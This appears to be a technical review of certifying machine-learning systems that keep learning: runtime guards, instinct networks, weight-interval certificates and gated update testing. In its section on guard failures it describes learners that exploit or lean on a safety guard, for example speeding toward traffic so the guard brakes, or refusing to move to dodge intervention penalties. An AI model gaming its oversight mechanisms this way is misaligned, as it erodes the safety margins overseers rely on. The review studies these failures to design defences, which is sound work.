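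Simulation was the right place for this work, and the small samples are understandable. The evaluators had to abandon one statistical comparison because it needed too much computing time. The teams also published unfavorable results, including the failed internal reward in the Pennsylvania search system and several HRL components that did not do what their designers predicted. A certifier can trust research groups more when they report such failures.

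The lack of a safety metric is harder to defend on these grounds. Safety limits were among DARPA's aims from the start, and HRL could have counted collisions with almost no effort. HRL itself concluded that an autonomous pilot must avoid crashes while it adapts, or its operators will stop trusting it. The company has since funded its own research on corner cases, the unfamiliar situations in which a system fails catastrophically because it was trained on too few examples of them.

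## Setting limits that learning cannot change

An autopilot that learns in flight will sometimes try a bad maneuver, so something outside the learner has to stop it before it causes a crash. Runtime assurance uses a separate, trusted component, called a guard, that monitors the autopilot and overrides it before it leaves safe conditions. The certifier examines the guard and leaves the learner uncertified.

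If engineers can show that a guard keeps a car from hitting anything ahead of it, whatever the learner commands, the result holds for the tested parameters θ₀ and every later version. They need not prove anything about the learned parameters. The guard must stay fixed, as DARPA asked of L2M's safety limits, so the learning software must not be able to write to the guard's memory or change its settings.

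### How a guard works

Zheng and colleagues build their runtime layer on an established design called the Simplex architecture. It has a learning controller, a monitor, a simpler controller that engineers have verified, and a mechanism for switching between the two controllers. Engineers set it up and run it as follows:

1. They list the states to avoid. A state is a set of measurable quantities, such as a car's speed and its distance from an obstacle.
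2. They build a backup controller simple enough to analyze completely, such as one that only brakes.
3. They work out the safe set, which contains every state from which the backup can still prevent harm. A car doing 100 km/h one meter from a wall is undamaged but already outside the safe set.
4. In use, the monitor measures the state at short intervals and calculates every state the car could reach before the backup takes effect, for any command the learner might give.
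5. If all those states are in the safe set, the learner keeps control until the next check. If any is not, the backup takes over.

A short proof by induction shows why this works. The car starts in the safe set. At each check, either every state it can reach is still in the set, or the backup takes over while it can still prevent harm. The car therefore never reaches a state on the list. The proof doesn't involve θ, but it assumes accurate measurements, a correct model of the car's motion and a working backup.

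A shield is similar, but it replaces single actions instead of taking over completely. *Safer Reinforcement Learning through Transferable Instinct Networks* (Grbic and Risi, 2021) describes a shield from 2018 that overrides any action that would break a rule written in temporal logic, a notation for sequences of events. For example, a rule might require a car to stop before it enters a junction. The paper also describes a method that estimates the probability that each action will lead to a catastrophe and blocks actions above a threshold, so its protection depends on how accurate the estimates are.

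### A braking example

Suppose a car is moving at 20 m/s (72 km/h) toward a stationary obstacle, and its brakes can slow it by at least 5 m/s every second. Once the brakes take hold, it needs 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 m to stop. A monitor that switched to the backup at 40 m would be too late, because the monitor and the brakes both take time to act.

Let the monitor check every 0.1 seconds and the brakes take another 0.3 seconds to respond, a total delay T of 0.4 seconds. In the worst case, the learner accelerates at 3 m/s² throughout. The distance sensor may also read up to 2 m too high. With speed v, acceleration a, braking b and sensor error e, the backup must take over unless the measured distance is greater than

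vT + ½aT² + (v + aT)²/(2b) + e

The first two terms give the distance covered during the delay, 8.24 m. By then the car is travelling at 21.2 m/s and needs another 44.9 m to stop. Adding 2 m for sensor error gives 55.2 m. If the monitor intervened only when the obstacle was 40 m away, the car could hit it at about 41 km/h, even with a perfect sensor.

The result depends heavily on how well the car can brake.

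| Road surface the guard assumes | Braking (m/s²) | Distance at which the backup takes over |
|---|---|---|
| Dry | 8 | 38 m |
| Wet | 5 | 55 m |
| Snow | 2 | 123 m |

A guard set for wet roads does not protect the car on snow, where it could still hit the obstacle at about 59 km/h. A guard set for snow would be safe on all three surfaces, but in ordinary traffic it would take over so often that the learner would rarely drive. Engineers could make the guard's setting depend on a measurement of the road surface, but then the certifier must also trust that measurement.

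The car can also switch rapidly between controllers if it returns control to the learner as soon as the state is safe again. A designer can avoid this by requiring an extra margin, say 20 m, before the switch back.

### HRL's reflexes

HRL's two safety components, reflexes and instincts, were the closest thing L2M had to a guard. Pilly reports that the reflex module prevented about 70% of collisions with surprise obstacles in the CARLA driving simulator, compared with 25% for random responses and 0% for an ordinary agent that had learned to drive only on roads without obstacles.

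These figures come from *An Online Data-Driven Emergency-Response Method for Autonomous Agents in Unforeseen Situations* (Maguire, Ketz and colleagues, 2021). Their module treats unfamiliar camera images as a sign of danger instead of using a list of dangerous states. Before use, the team trains an autoencoder on ordinary driving. An autoencoder is a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. This one reconstructs familiar scenes well and unfamiliar ones badly, so the average error per pixel measures how unfamiliar a scene is.

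On the road, the module fits a curve to the last 15 errors and projects it seven time steps ahead. If at least the last three projected errors exceed a threshold, the module takes over steering, throttle and brakes for 30 time steps. The car has under two seconds to find a response. The module tries an action, measures how quickly the error rises or falls, and uses the result to choose the next action. It explores at first, then stays close to actions that have worked. The method assumes that actions that make the scene more familiar usually also make the car safer.

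The tests used nine stationary obstacles, including parked cars, a garbage container and a vending machine. At 20 km/h, the module avoided 71% of collisions on average, against 24% for random actions. At 30 km/h the figures were 68.8% and 25%, but the researchers triggered the response by hand, so those runs tested the maneuver but not the detection. Success varied widely between obstacles, ranging at 30 km/h from 90% for a garbage container to 25% for a car on a curved road.

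Plain braking would have been a more useful comparison than random actions. Maguire and colleagues report that the module typically detected an obstacle about 8 m away. At 20 km/h, a car that brakes at 7 m/s² after a 0.2-second delay stops in about 3.3 m. Braking hard on every alarm might therefore have worked better than the module, at least at that speed. The researchers were not trying to build the best collision-avoidance system, and their method could help when nobody knows the right emergency action in advance. But a certifier who already has a reliable backup should prefer it to one that must experiment during the emergency.

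The alarm could also weaken as the system learns. In these tests any obstacle raised the autoencoder's error because it had been trained only on clear roads. If the car later retrained the autoencoder on its own experience, including roads with parked cars, those cars might no longer raise the error. The autoencoder would have to stay frozen to keep the alarm as tested, but it would then also raise alarms for harmless new scenes.

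An earlier version of the module tried to predict emergencies in Atari games, which proved harder than responding to them. One approach compared the screen with saved images from shortly before the player lost a life. It missed all 50 deaths in a test. For the full trial, Pilly replaced prediction with a second copy of the game, in which the module could try actions before the real player took them. Over the first 25,000 training steps, deaths fell by 25.3% in Space Invaders and 41.0% in River Raid, with three runs per condition. These results show what reflexes could achieve with perfect foresight, which a real car doesn't have. Pilly lists reliable prediction as still unsolved.

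Pilly also proposed using reflexes to guard software updates. A car that has driven on rural roads for months might receive a new driving policy that engineers tested mainly in cities. The car would run each action of the new policy through its own learned model of the local roads, and a reflex would take over if the model predicted an accident. This could catch problems that the engineers' tests missed. But the guard would depend on a model that the car learned by itself, so the certifier would need separate evidence for that model.

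### HRL's instinct network

The instinct network is a second neural network that can override the one that is learning. Grbic and Risi's *Safe Reinforcement Learning through Meta-learned Instincts* (2020) describes the first version, in which simulated evolution set the instinct's parameters before use. Those parameters then stayed fixed while the main network went on learning. The 2021 version replaced evolution with a two-stage procedure that needs less computation. First, an agent learns to reach a goal in a simulator with no hazards. The researchers then freeze that agent, add hazards, and train the instinct to keep the agent out of them. The agent runs into many hazards at this stage, which does no harm in a simulator and gives the instinct plenty of examples to learn from.

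In use, the instinct receives the sensor readings and the learner's proposed action. It outputs an action of its own and a number m between 0 and 1 that sets how much control the learner keeps:

final action = m × learner's action + (1 − m) × instinct's action

At m = 1 the learner has full control, and at m = 0 the instinct does. In between, the formula mixes their actions, which can be dangerous even when both actions are safe. If the learner would pass an obstacle on the left and the instinct on the right, an equal mix drives straight into it. A guard that switches fully between controllers avoids this problem.

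Grbic and Risi tested the instinct in Safety Gym, a set of simulated navigation tasks with circular hazard zones. A learner starting from random parameters had to press the correct one of four buttons or push a box to a goal. With the instinct, the median number of violations on the button task was 608 per training run of about 64,500 episodes, each 1,000 steps long. This is less than one violation per hundred episodes, during the period when a learner is usually most dangerous.

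According to Pilly's summary, the instinct led to about 10,000 times fewer violations than a standard learner. That figure can't be for the button task, because the standard learner would have needed about six million violations and the chart's scale runs only to 60,000. The chart implies a reduction of roughly a hundredfold. The larger figure could fit the box-pushing task, where the scale runs to 300,000 and the instinct avoided hazards almost completely. A hundredfold reduction is still a strong result, but a certifier who wants to use the larger figure should ask which comparison it came from.

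The protection made the agent move more cautiously and score slightly lower on the button task, and hazards sometimes left it stuck. The method also assumes that hazards look the same in every task, so an instinct trained to avoid one kind of obstacle may not respond to another.

The formula for training the instinct also has a flaw, at least as the paper prints it:

reward = (1 − 100h) × m × r × 15

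Here h is 1 in a hazard and 0 elsewhere, and r is the agent's progress toward its goal. If the agent moves toward the goal through a hazard, the first factor is −99 and the instinct gets a large penalty, as intended. But if the agent moves away from the goal in a hazard, r is also negative, so the instinct gets a large reward. This flaw may have mattered little in the experiments because the pre-trained agent mostly headed for its goal, but it shows why a certifier should examine how developers trained a guard as well as how it scored.

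An instinct with frozen parameters is easier to test than a network that keeps learning, but how well it works still depends on the learner, because its input includes the learner's proposed actions. Tests with one learner may therefore be poor evidence of how well the instinct will work with a later one that proposes different actions. A tester could partly address this by searching for the most dangerous proposals in each situation instead of using typical ones.

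HRL added the instinct network to its driving system for the month-15 evaluation. The team trained it using an agent that drove aggressively and so had many collisions. For month 21, all the teams agreed to use no training before deployment, which ruled out the instinct network. HRL also left out the reflexes, because they needed camera images and a way to brake, and the grid worlds had neither. The month-21 test therefore gave no evidence about either safety component.

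### Limited authority in NASA's F-15 flights

In the 2000s, more than a decade before L2M, NASA's Intelligent Flight Control System project flew a modified F-15 with neural networks that adapted in flight. The engineers simulated damage, for example by locking a tail surface in place, and the networks adjusted the controls to make the aircraft handle more normally.

The networks added a correction to the commands of a conventional controller, and software limited how far and how fast that correction could change. If the correction stayed beyond the limits, the system turned the networks off and returned to conventional control. The pilot could do the same at any time.

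Limiting a learner's authority in this way is simpler than calculating a full safe set. Suppose the network can move a control surface by at most 2 degrees, and the conventional controller can always move it 5 degrees the other way. The engineers then only need to show that the aircraft stays controllable with any error of up to 2 degrees, which they can test without knowing what the network will learn. However, the network can't compensate for damage that needs a correction of 10 degrees. Raising the limit would let it correct for more severe damage, but would also make its errors more dangerous.

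DARPA's Assured Autonomy program, also announced in 2017, dealt with the safety of learning systems more directly than L2M. In one of its test cases, a neural network steered an aircraft along a taxiway using camera images, while separate monitors could stop the aircraft if the network seemed unreliable. Taxiing suits runtime assurance well because an aircraft on the ground can usually stop. The same approach may not work in the air, where the backup has to keep the aircraft flying.

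### When the limits themselves must change

Designers who set fixed limits assume that the machine will stay roughly as they built it. DARPA started another program for cases where it doesn't. Its call for proposals, *Learning Introspective Control (LINC)* (2021), offered up to $24 million for controllers that can handle battle damage and field modifications. A LINC controller continually compares a vehicle's behavior with a learned model of it. When the two differ in a way that threatens stability, the controller updates both the control law and the operating limits.

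One of DARPA's examples is a truck with an antenna added to its roof, which raises its center of gravity. Suppose the truck's left and right wheels are 2 m apart and its center of gravity is 1.4 m above the ground before the antenna is added. On a bend with a 50 m radius, it would start to tip at about 67 km/h. If the antenna raises the center of gravity to 1.8 m, it would start to tip at about 59 km/h. A guard with a fixed limit of 63 km/h, which was safe before the change, would then allow speeds at which the truck could roll over.

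Learned limits bring back the original problem, because a mistake in learning can move the limit itself. DARPA warns that with one existing type of adaptive controller, a faulty sensor can lead to an adaptation that damages the system. LINC addresses this by cross-checking many sensors and comparing several explanations of a change before acting on one. A safer compromise for a certifier would be to let learning tighten a fixed limit but never loosen it. The truck could then learn to take the bend at 55 km/h, but a faulty sensor could not raise its limit to 80 km/h. Protection on the modified truck would still depend on learning the new limit correctly. The rule also works only if slower is always safer, which is not true of an aircraft.

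LINC's planned tests were closer to what a certifier needs than L2M's simulations. Teams would drive a small Army robot by remote control over a real course of about 10 by 20 meters, with slopes of up to 30% and surfaces such as sand and gravel. DARPA would release the details only shortly before each exercise, so teams could not train for a particular course.

### How a guard can fail

Some harms can't be defined by physical states that a guard can measure. A guard could keep Teledyne's drone at a safe height and away from buildings, but no limit on its motion would stop it from mistaking an ambulance for an ordinary van. To block that error, the guard would have to identify the vehicle correctly, which is the learner's task. Guards written in temporal logic can also block harmful sequences of events, but only when a sensor can reliably recognize each event.

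The same dependence on recognition affects more ordinary limits. Zheng and colleagues point out that safety requirements refer to objects and the relations between them, while cameras supply pixels. Some component has to identify those objects and relations from the pixels, and its errors also affect the guard. If that component misses a pedestrian, the monitor calculates a safe distance to the next visible obstacle, and the proof does not protect the pedestrian. Zheng and colleagues recommend that such components report "unknown" when conditions exceed what they can handle. The guard can then slow the car instead of assuming the road is empty because nothing was detected.

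They also cite recent work on error bounds that are derived from data and vary with the situation. In the braking example, such a bound might replace the fixed 2 m allowance with 1 m at short range and 6 m at long range. These bounds are statistical, so a proof of collision avoidance that uses them holds only with some probability, and only in conditions similar to those in the data.

A guard adds much less protection if it shares sensors with the learner. Suppose a car's learner fails to brake for one obstacle in 100, and the guard's sensor misses one in 1,000. If the failures are independent, the car hits one obstacle in 100,000. If both rely on the same camera and the learner also misses every obstacle the guard misses, the car hits one in 1,000. A separate radar would therefore probably improve safety more than a better monitoring algorithm.

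The backup can also be dangerous. Suppose the car in the braking example stops as quickly as it can on a wet motorway, with a truck behind it at the same speed. If the truck's driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and the truck brakes at only 4 m/s², it needs 80 m to stop, while the car needs 40 m. Any truck less than 40 m behind will hit the car. Engineers can add the truck's position to the state and shrink the safe set, but in some situations neither braking nor continuing will be safe. The guard has to keep the car out of those situations, perhaps by changing lanes earlier, and a backup that can change lanes is no longer simple.

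Over time, the learner may come to rely on the guard. Grbic and Risi's method penalizes the learner when the agent enters a hazard. If the instinct keeps the agent out, the learner receives no penalty, even if the action it proposed was dangerous. The learner may therefore never learn to avoid the hazard by itself. Grbic and Risi did not report how their trained agents behaved without the instinct, which would have shown how much the learner relied on it.

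A guard that almost never fails can still become inadequate if the learner uses it too often. Suppose the guard fails once in every 100,000 times it has to act. If the learner needs it once a month, the chance of a failure is about 0.01% a year. But a learner rewarded for speed might learn to drive at full speed toward every queue of traffic and let the guard brake. If it does this 20 times a day, the chance that the same guard fails rises to about 7% a year.

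Developers can discourage this by penalizing the learner each time the guard intervenes. A learner might also avoid the penalty by refusing to move, so developers need to design it carefully. A certifier can require the system to log every intervention and set a maximum rate, above which learning stops and someone investigates. That maximum should be the intervention rate the certifier assumed when approving the guard.

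## Proving that an update preserves a tested property

A guard that limits a drone's actions can't correct it when it mistakes an ambulance for an ordinary van. To protect a skill like recognition, engineers can limit the learner's parameters instead. They prove a property, such as a minimum accuracy, for every set of parameters in a region around the tested values, called an invariant region, and then allow only updates that stay inside it. The proof then covers every later version, whereas a proof about the tested parameters alone would no longer apply after the first update.

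### A case with two weights

Suppose a car brakes when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is positive, and testing ended with w₁ = 2 and w₂ = −1. For the input (1, 1), the output is 1, so the car brakes. Now let learning change w₁ by at most 0.1 and w₂ by at most 0.2. The output for the same input then has these limits:

lowest: 1.9 − 1.2 = 0.7

highest: 2.1 − 0.8 = 1.3

The sign can't change, so the car brakes for this input whatever it learns. To enforce the limits, the training software clips each weight to its range after every step. If a step would change the weights to w₁ = 2.4 and w₂ = −1.1, the software sets w₁ to 2.1 and keeps w₂ at −1.1. Unlike a weight under EWC's penalty, a clipped weight can't leave its range, however large the update from the new task.

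The proof covers only the input (1, 1). For the input (1, 1.8), the tested output is 0.2, but the same ranges allow any output from −0.26 to 0.66, so the car might stop braking. Cutting both allowances to 40% of their current size would keep that output positive too, but would leave the car less room to learn. Each input added to the proof may require narrower ranges.

An engineer can also use the calculation to bound d, the fraction of situations in which behavior changes. If the ranges rule out a changed answer on 970 of 1,000 sampled inputs, no version inside the region can differ from the tested one on more than 3% of that sample.

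### Boxes inside boxes

If each parameter has its own allowed range, the allowed region is a box with one dimension per parameter. Wołczyk and colleagues (2022), in *Continual Learning with Guarantees via Weight Interval Constraints*, used such boxes to limit forgetting over a sequence of tasks. Their method, InterContiNet, trains the network on a task and then shrinks a box around the trained parameters until even the worst parameters in the box would reach at least a chosen share of the current accuracy. The box for the next task must lie inside that one.

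In one experiment, the network reached 95.3% accuracy on its first task. With the share set at 95%, accuracy on that task could not fall below 0.95 × 95.3%, or about 90.5%. With the share set at 5%, accuracy still stayed above 90% for the whole run, although the guaranteed minimum was below 5%. Accuracy in practice can therefore be far above the worst case in a box, but only the guaranteed figure belongs in an assurance case.

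The table gives InterContiNet's average accuracy after five tasks, each with two handwritten digits. Learning without Forgetting (LwF) penalizes changes in the network's outputs but offers no guarantee.

| What the network must do | InterContiNet | EWC | LwF | All tasks trained together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose between two digits, knowing which pair | 98.9% | 97.0% | 97.0% | 99.7% |
| Give one of two labels, not knowing which pair | 77.8% | 76.9% | 82.8% | 99.0% |
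| Choose among all ten digits | 40.7% | 18.9% | 49.4% | 98.5% |

InterContiNet did at least as well as EWC and added a guarantee against forgetting. But its accuracy in the hardest setting was below 50%, so such a guarantee is not evidence that the system learned the new tasks well. On small color photographs in the easiest setting, LwF scored 93.0% and InterContiNet scored 72.6%.

Wołczyk and colleagues computed their guarantees on training examples, so the figures may not hold for new examples. Their method also can't handle batch normalization, a common network component that rescales signals using running averages, because nobody can bound the future values of those averages.

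### Finding a larger box

*Provably Safe Model Updates* treats the box as something to optimize. InterContiNet accepts any box that meets the requirement, but a larger one usually leaves more room for later learning. The procedure has six steps:

1. Train the model on the first task and choose a minimum accuracy for that task.
2. Put a box around the trained parameters. For each example, push the ranges through the network layer by layer, as in the two-weight case. This gives the lowest possible score for the correct answer and the highest possible score for every other answer.
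3. Count an example as safe if the correct answer wins even with those scores. The share of safe examples is the worst-case accuracy.
4. Widen the ranges by gradient steps, with a penalty that grows whenever the worst case falls below the minimum. Accuracy changes in jumps, so this step uses the probability given to the correct answer instead.
5. Recompute the worst case with true accuracy and record it as the certificate.
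6. Train on the next task, clipping every parameter to its range after each step. Then compute a box for that task and keep only the overlap of the two.

Pushing ranges through the network takes at most four times as much computation as an ordinary run. Learning two digit tasks took 43 seconds with this method, including 13 seconds to find the box, compared with 16 seconds for plain training and 70 seconds for InterContiNet.

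The largest box was not the most useful. As the optimization continued, it gave wide ranges to weights that hardly affected the output and almost no room to vary to the weights that the next task needed. The researchers therefore saved boxes along the way and stopped the optimization early. During later training, the software can choose the saved box that best suits the new task.

The certificate also needs a correction for sampling, which InterContiNet lacks. If N independent examples give a worst-case accuracy, the true figure is, with confidence 1 − β, at most this much lower:

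√(ln(1/β) / 2N)

At 95% confidence, the correction is 1.2 percentage points for 10,000 examples and 8.7 points for 200. A variant of the method stores old examples and recomputes the box from 200 per task, so its certificates should use the larger correction. The formula also assumes that the examples are separate from those used to train the model or fit the box. The published algorithm uses one dataset for both, so a certifier should ask for a certificate computed on fresh examples.

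### What the certificates cost

All the experiments certified accuracy, although the method could also certify other properties that engineers can write as a formula. For handwritten digits, the box and the later updates covered the whole of a tiny network, whose two convolutional layers have about 1,800 parameters in total. For color photographs, the researchers trained all of a standard 18-layer network on the first task, then restricted the box and later updates to its final part. For text, they trained a single layer on top of frozen language models from five suppliers. One set of tests moved a hate-speech classifier from one dataset to five others, and another moved a sentiment classifier from English to other languages.

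Average accuracy was mostly competitive with that of methods that offer no guarantee, and the certificates for text were high enough to be useful. On the new text dataset, certified updates were sometimes slightly less accurate than the baseline and sometimes matched or beat it. But the hate-speech baseline used only one of the five language models, so for the other four, any difference from the baseline may reflect the change of model as well as the box.

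The loss of accuracy on new tasks was clearer in a test where the network had to learn a second pair of digits while choosing among all the digits seen so far. With an ordinary box, its accuracy on the new pair averaged 20%. Freezing the 5% of weights that mattered most to the old task raised this to 39%. When the researchers used a sample of data from the next task to decide which weights needed room to change, accuracy reached 73%.

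The look-ahead sample suits a planned change, such as adding a language. For an unforeseen change, a developer would have to either accept results closer to the lower figures or certify a weaker property to get a larger box.

### Keeping a policy away from known hazards

Accuracy is an average, so it is a poor measure of particular dangers. *SafeAdapt* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) uses the same kind of box to protect specific safe actions in reinforcement learning, where a policy chooses an agent's actions. An engineer labels every action that could lead straight into a hazard, and the method finds a box in which the policy's preferred action is safe in every dangerous state.

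The proof requires that, in a state with M safe actions, the policy gives those actions a total probability above M/(M + 1). With two safe actions, the total must exceed two-thirds. At least one of them then has a probability above one-third, while all the unsafe actions together have less than one-third, so the most probable action is safe. A simple majority would not be enough, because a policy could give two safe actions probabilities of 0.38 and 0.23 and an unsafe one 0.39. The safe actions would have 61% of the total, but the agent would take the unsafe one.

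In one test, an agent learned to cross a frozen lake with holes, laid out as a four-by-four grid, and then learned to cross one with the holes in different places. The table shows averages over ten training runs.

| Method used for the second lake | Safe trips on the old lake | Reward on the old lake | Reward on the new lake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 10% | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| EWC | 60% | 0.30 | 1.00 |
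| SafeAdapt | 100% | 0.90 | 1.00 |

After plain training, the agent still chose safely in 88% of the dangerous squares, but a single bad choice on its usual route ruined most trips. A certifier who saw only the 88% figure would badly underestimate the risk.

An update can preserve the safety guarantee and still make the agent perform worse on its old task. In a second game, the agent collected apples and avoided poisoned ones. After a certified update it remained safe on the old layout, but its reward there fell from 1.96 to 0.91, no better than after plain training. The proof also covers only the old hazards, so the agent could fall into any number of holes while learning on a new lake without breaking the guarantee.

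Anisimov and colleagues point out that a runtime guard may hide forgetting, because it blocks dangerous actions while the policy gets worse. A certified box prevents such forgetting for the listed hazards. Their approach depends on a complete list of dangerous states, which can be compiled for a grid but not for a car that relies on a camera. On an eight-by-eight grid, the largest they tried, safety on the old lake stayed perfect, but performance on the new one dropped modestly.

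### Learning inside the rounding of a released file

In *In-Cell Learning*, Liu and colleagues also confine each weight to a range, but the ranges come from rounding. Suppose a compressed model can store only the values 0, 0.2 and 0.4 for some weight, and the released file contains the code for 0.2. Any value between 0.1 and 0.3 rounds back to that code. With a safety margin of 1% of the width at each end, the weight can move by up to 0.098 either way. The method, CellFill, writes it as

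w = 0.2 + 0.098 × tanh(z)

and trains z instead of w. The tanh function always lies between −1 and 1, so no training step can push the weight out of its range, and no clipping is needed.

Rounding the updated weights provably recovers the released codes if the rounding uses the scale factors shipped with the release and the stored weights are precise enough to respect the margin. The update is a separate file, so an operator can restore the released model exactly by deleting that file.

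The proof does not cover the model's behavior. In one case, a training run on a model with 4 billion parameters went wrong, and the researchers then clipped the model's weights into their ranges. Every weight passed the rounding check, but the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, was about 2.1 million, compared with 24 for the original model. A misleading or harmful update would pass the check just as easily.

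CellFill taught ten compressed models between 83% and 99% of a set of real facts. In one case, recall rose from 1.6% to 95.7%, while perplexity on unrelated text rose from 28.7 to 48.3. Staying inside the ranges seemed to reduce recall only slightly by itself. Over three paired runs, recall was 58.9% with a constrained method and 59.3% with an unconstrained one, but these runs are too few to rule out a loss of five percentage points.

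The guarantee failed when its conditions were not met. In a model with 8 billion parameters, 37,443 weights left their ranges after one update because 16-bit storage was too coarse for the narrowest ranges. Storing the weights at 32 bits removed every violation, and so did freezing the 272,192 weights at risk. The researchers also used the ranges to estimate how far behavior could drift, but they do not offer this estimate as a certificate because it was too low by a factor of up to 383.

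Here too, updates use up the room for further learning. In tests on a 1.7-billion-parameter model, each update after the first typically left 78–85% of the room left by the previous one. Liu and colleagues estimate that all the updates together could add only about 2.3 to 3.4 times as much knowledge as the first, though this assumes that learning is proportional to room, which was not true for one of the models. Rounding the updated model into a new file restores the room. Five such renewals lowered scores on standard tests by an average of 0.8 points, and each produced a new release that someone would have to approve.

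Nobody knows whether this cycle can go on indefinitely. Over nine renewals in one sequence, the scale factors grew by a third and had not stabilized. The experiments taught facts, and it is unknown whether the method can also teach skills. The longest sequences had six learning tasks.

The method mostly helps a certifier with records and recovery. An inspector can confirm which release a running model came from and be sure that the operator can restore that release. The inspector has to check the scale factors as well as the codes, because replacing the scale factors could change the model's behavior without changing any code.

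### Proving or testing one update at a time

A developer can also leave learning unrestricted and verify each new version before it takes control. Standard verifiers for neural networks fix the weights and prove a property for a whole range of inputs, which is the reverse of the box methods. Many networks are built from neurons that output zero when their input is negative (off) and pass it on unchanged otherwise (on). Once a verifier assumes which neurons are on and which are off, the network reduces to a linear formula. The verifier therefore splits the problem into a tree of cases, splitting further wherever it can't yet reach an answer. Thirty undecided neurons can produce up to about a billion cases, so choosing good splits saves a lot of computation.

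A small update often leaves most of that tree useful. The method in *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (2023) starts the new proof from a modified version of the old tree and gives priority to the kinds of split that worked well before. *Incremental Satisfiability Modulo Theory for Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2023) describes a related technique that reuses the proofs for individual cases. If the old network violated the property, the verifier first looks for a counterexample in the case where it found the last one. The saving depends on the size of the change, because after a large update many old results no longer apply and the verifier may have to do even more searching.

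Incremental verification restricts learning less than a box does, because it allows any update that can be proved to preserve the tested property. But a box gives its guarantee in advance, while incremental verification needs a proof for every update, perhaps run on board the vehicle, and the learning is wasted if the proof fails.

When a proof is not possible, a learning algorithm can instead require strong statistical evidence, an approach Thomas and colleagues (2019) developed in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*. The user defines the unwanted behavior and sets an acceptable probability of error. The algorithm uses part of its data to choose a candidate and the rest to test it. It returns the candidate only if the test shows, with the required confidence, that the candidate avoids the unwanted behavior. Otherwise it reports that it found no solution, and the old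 version can stay in use.

Suppose an insulin pump must limit dangerously low blood sugar to fewer than 5% of days. In a test of a new dosing policy, it occurs on 3% of 1,000 independent days. At 95% confidence, the sampling correction is 3.9 points, so the true rate could be as high as 6.9%, and the algorithm rejects the policy. If the test rate were still 3% over 4,000 days, the upper limit would be 4.9%, and the policy would pass.

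The developer may have no test days under the new policy and must then estimate its results from records of the old one. The usual method gives more weight to recorded actions that the new policy would choose more often than the old one did. If the pump's old policy chose a certain dose on 10% of occasions and the new one would choose it on 50%, each record of that dose counts five times. Over a series of decisions these weights multiply, so a few records can dominate the estimate.

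Long sequences also weaken guarantees that rely on limiting how far a new policy departs from the old one. Anisimov and colleagues discuss SPoRt, a method that caps how much more likely each action can become. If the cap is 10% and the old policy has a one in 1,000 chance of an accident per trip, the chance under the new policy is at most 0.001 × 1.1^T for a trip with T decisions. This limit is 0.26% after ten decisions, but after 73 it exceeds 100% and provides no guarantee.

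Repeated testing also increases the total risk of accepting an unsafe update. A test at 95% confidence can wrongly accept an unsafe update up to 5% of the time. To keep the total risk at 5% over a year of daily updates, each test needs about 99.986% confidence, which takes about three times as much data. Updates inside a certified box don't add to the risk, because one certificate covers them all.

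### Loose bounds and properties nobody can write down

The box methods don't yet scale to whole large networks, mainly because calculating ranges layer by layer overestimates how much the output can vary. Take the two-weight output, which lies between 0.7 and 1.3, and suppose a later layer copies it twice and subtracts one copy from the other. The true result is always zero, but the range calculation treats the copies as unrelated and gives −0.6 to 0.6. Such errors build up with depth, so proving anything useful about a deep network requires very narrow ranges in the early layers. *Provably Safe Model Updates* acknowledges that these layers may end up effectively frozen. Tighter calculations take more computing time.

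Freezing the early layers may be acceptable for a classifier that needs a new category, but it seriously restricts a car that must learn to see through a new kind of fog, because early layers process the raw image. None of these experiments was comparable to the camera-based driving in HRL's simulator, where a system learns from images and acts continuously.

If 1% of the test images show cyclists, a model could miss every cyclist and still satisfy a guarantee of 90% accuracy. A certifier can ask for a separate guarantee for cyclists, but that requires enough images of them. With 100 images, the sampling correction alone is 12 percentage points.

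Some properties are hard to express even as a set of examples. An engineer can label a hole in a frozen lake, but not every way a car might confuse other drivers. Developers of language models face the same problem when they try to find the parameters behind safe behavior and keep them fixed. *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?* (2026) examined four methods for finding these parameters and found that the ones identified varied with the dataset, with no stable overlap. A developer who protected the parameters found with one dataset could therefore leave unprotected many that another dataset would have identified.

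## Testing updates before release and watching them afterwards

A proof can guarantee only the properties that engineers can write down. For everything else, a developer has to test each changed model before it takes control and then watch how it behaves in use.

### The gating procedure

A gated learning cycle has eight steps:

1. Collect experience, recording where each example came from and which version was running.
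2. Train a candidate on a copy of the model while the current version stays in control.
3. Run regression tests, which repeat old tasks to find any skill that the update has damaged.
4. Compare the candidate with a fixed reference version, usually the one that the certifier approved.
5. Run the candidate silently beside the current version. It receives the same inputs, but its outputs control nothing.
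6. Release it in stages, starting with a few machines.
7. Monitor the released version.
8. Roll back to an earlier version if the new one does badly.

In *AEGIS*, Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues (2026) built software for much of this cycle and tried it on two medical tasks, predicting sepsis and outlining brain tumors. AEGIS keeps a fixed test set that is never used for training. It also tests the model on each new batch of patient data before adding that batch to the training data. The software either approves each candidate version, approves it with extra monitoring, sends it to clinicians or rejects it. A separate alarm shows whether the version already in use has a problem.

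In the sepsis trial, the reference model detected 72.3% of cases. One candidate detected 70.2%, which was above the 66% minimum but 2.1 points below the reference. The rules allowed a drop of only 1.5 points, so AEGIS sent the candidate to clinicians. AEGIS approved the next candidate, even though it was 2.6 points below the reference. The rules seem to set the comparison aside when the separate alarm fires at the same time. That exception may be justified, but a certifier should look for such exceptions before relying on the limit.

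Silent running (step 5) can save a lot of labeling, because only disagreements between the two versions can change the failure rate. Suppose they disagree on 100 of 10,000 situations. Experts check those 100 and find that only the new version is wrong in 40 and only the current version is wrong in 60. The new version's failure rate is therefore 0.2 percentage points lower, and the experts didn't have to label the other 9,900 situations. But the new version never acts during silent running, so if it would have braked later than the current version, the test can't show what would have happened next.

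A staged release can show this, at some risk. If each of 1,000 cars makes ten drives a day and an update fails on 1% of drives, releasing it to every car would cause about 100 failures on the first day, while releasing it to ten cars would cause about one. But the smaller release produces evidence more slowly. Ten cars would need 30 days to complete the 3,000 failure-free drives that rule out a failure rate above 0.1%, while 100 cars would need three days.

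### How small losses add up

Test scores are noisy, so a gate usually accepts an update that scores slightly below the version it replaces. Suppose the allowance is one point and the current version scores 95. Ten updates could each lose one point and pass, and the system would end at 85. Statisticians call a similar decline in drugs bio-creep, which can happen when each new drug only has to be nearly as good as the last.

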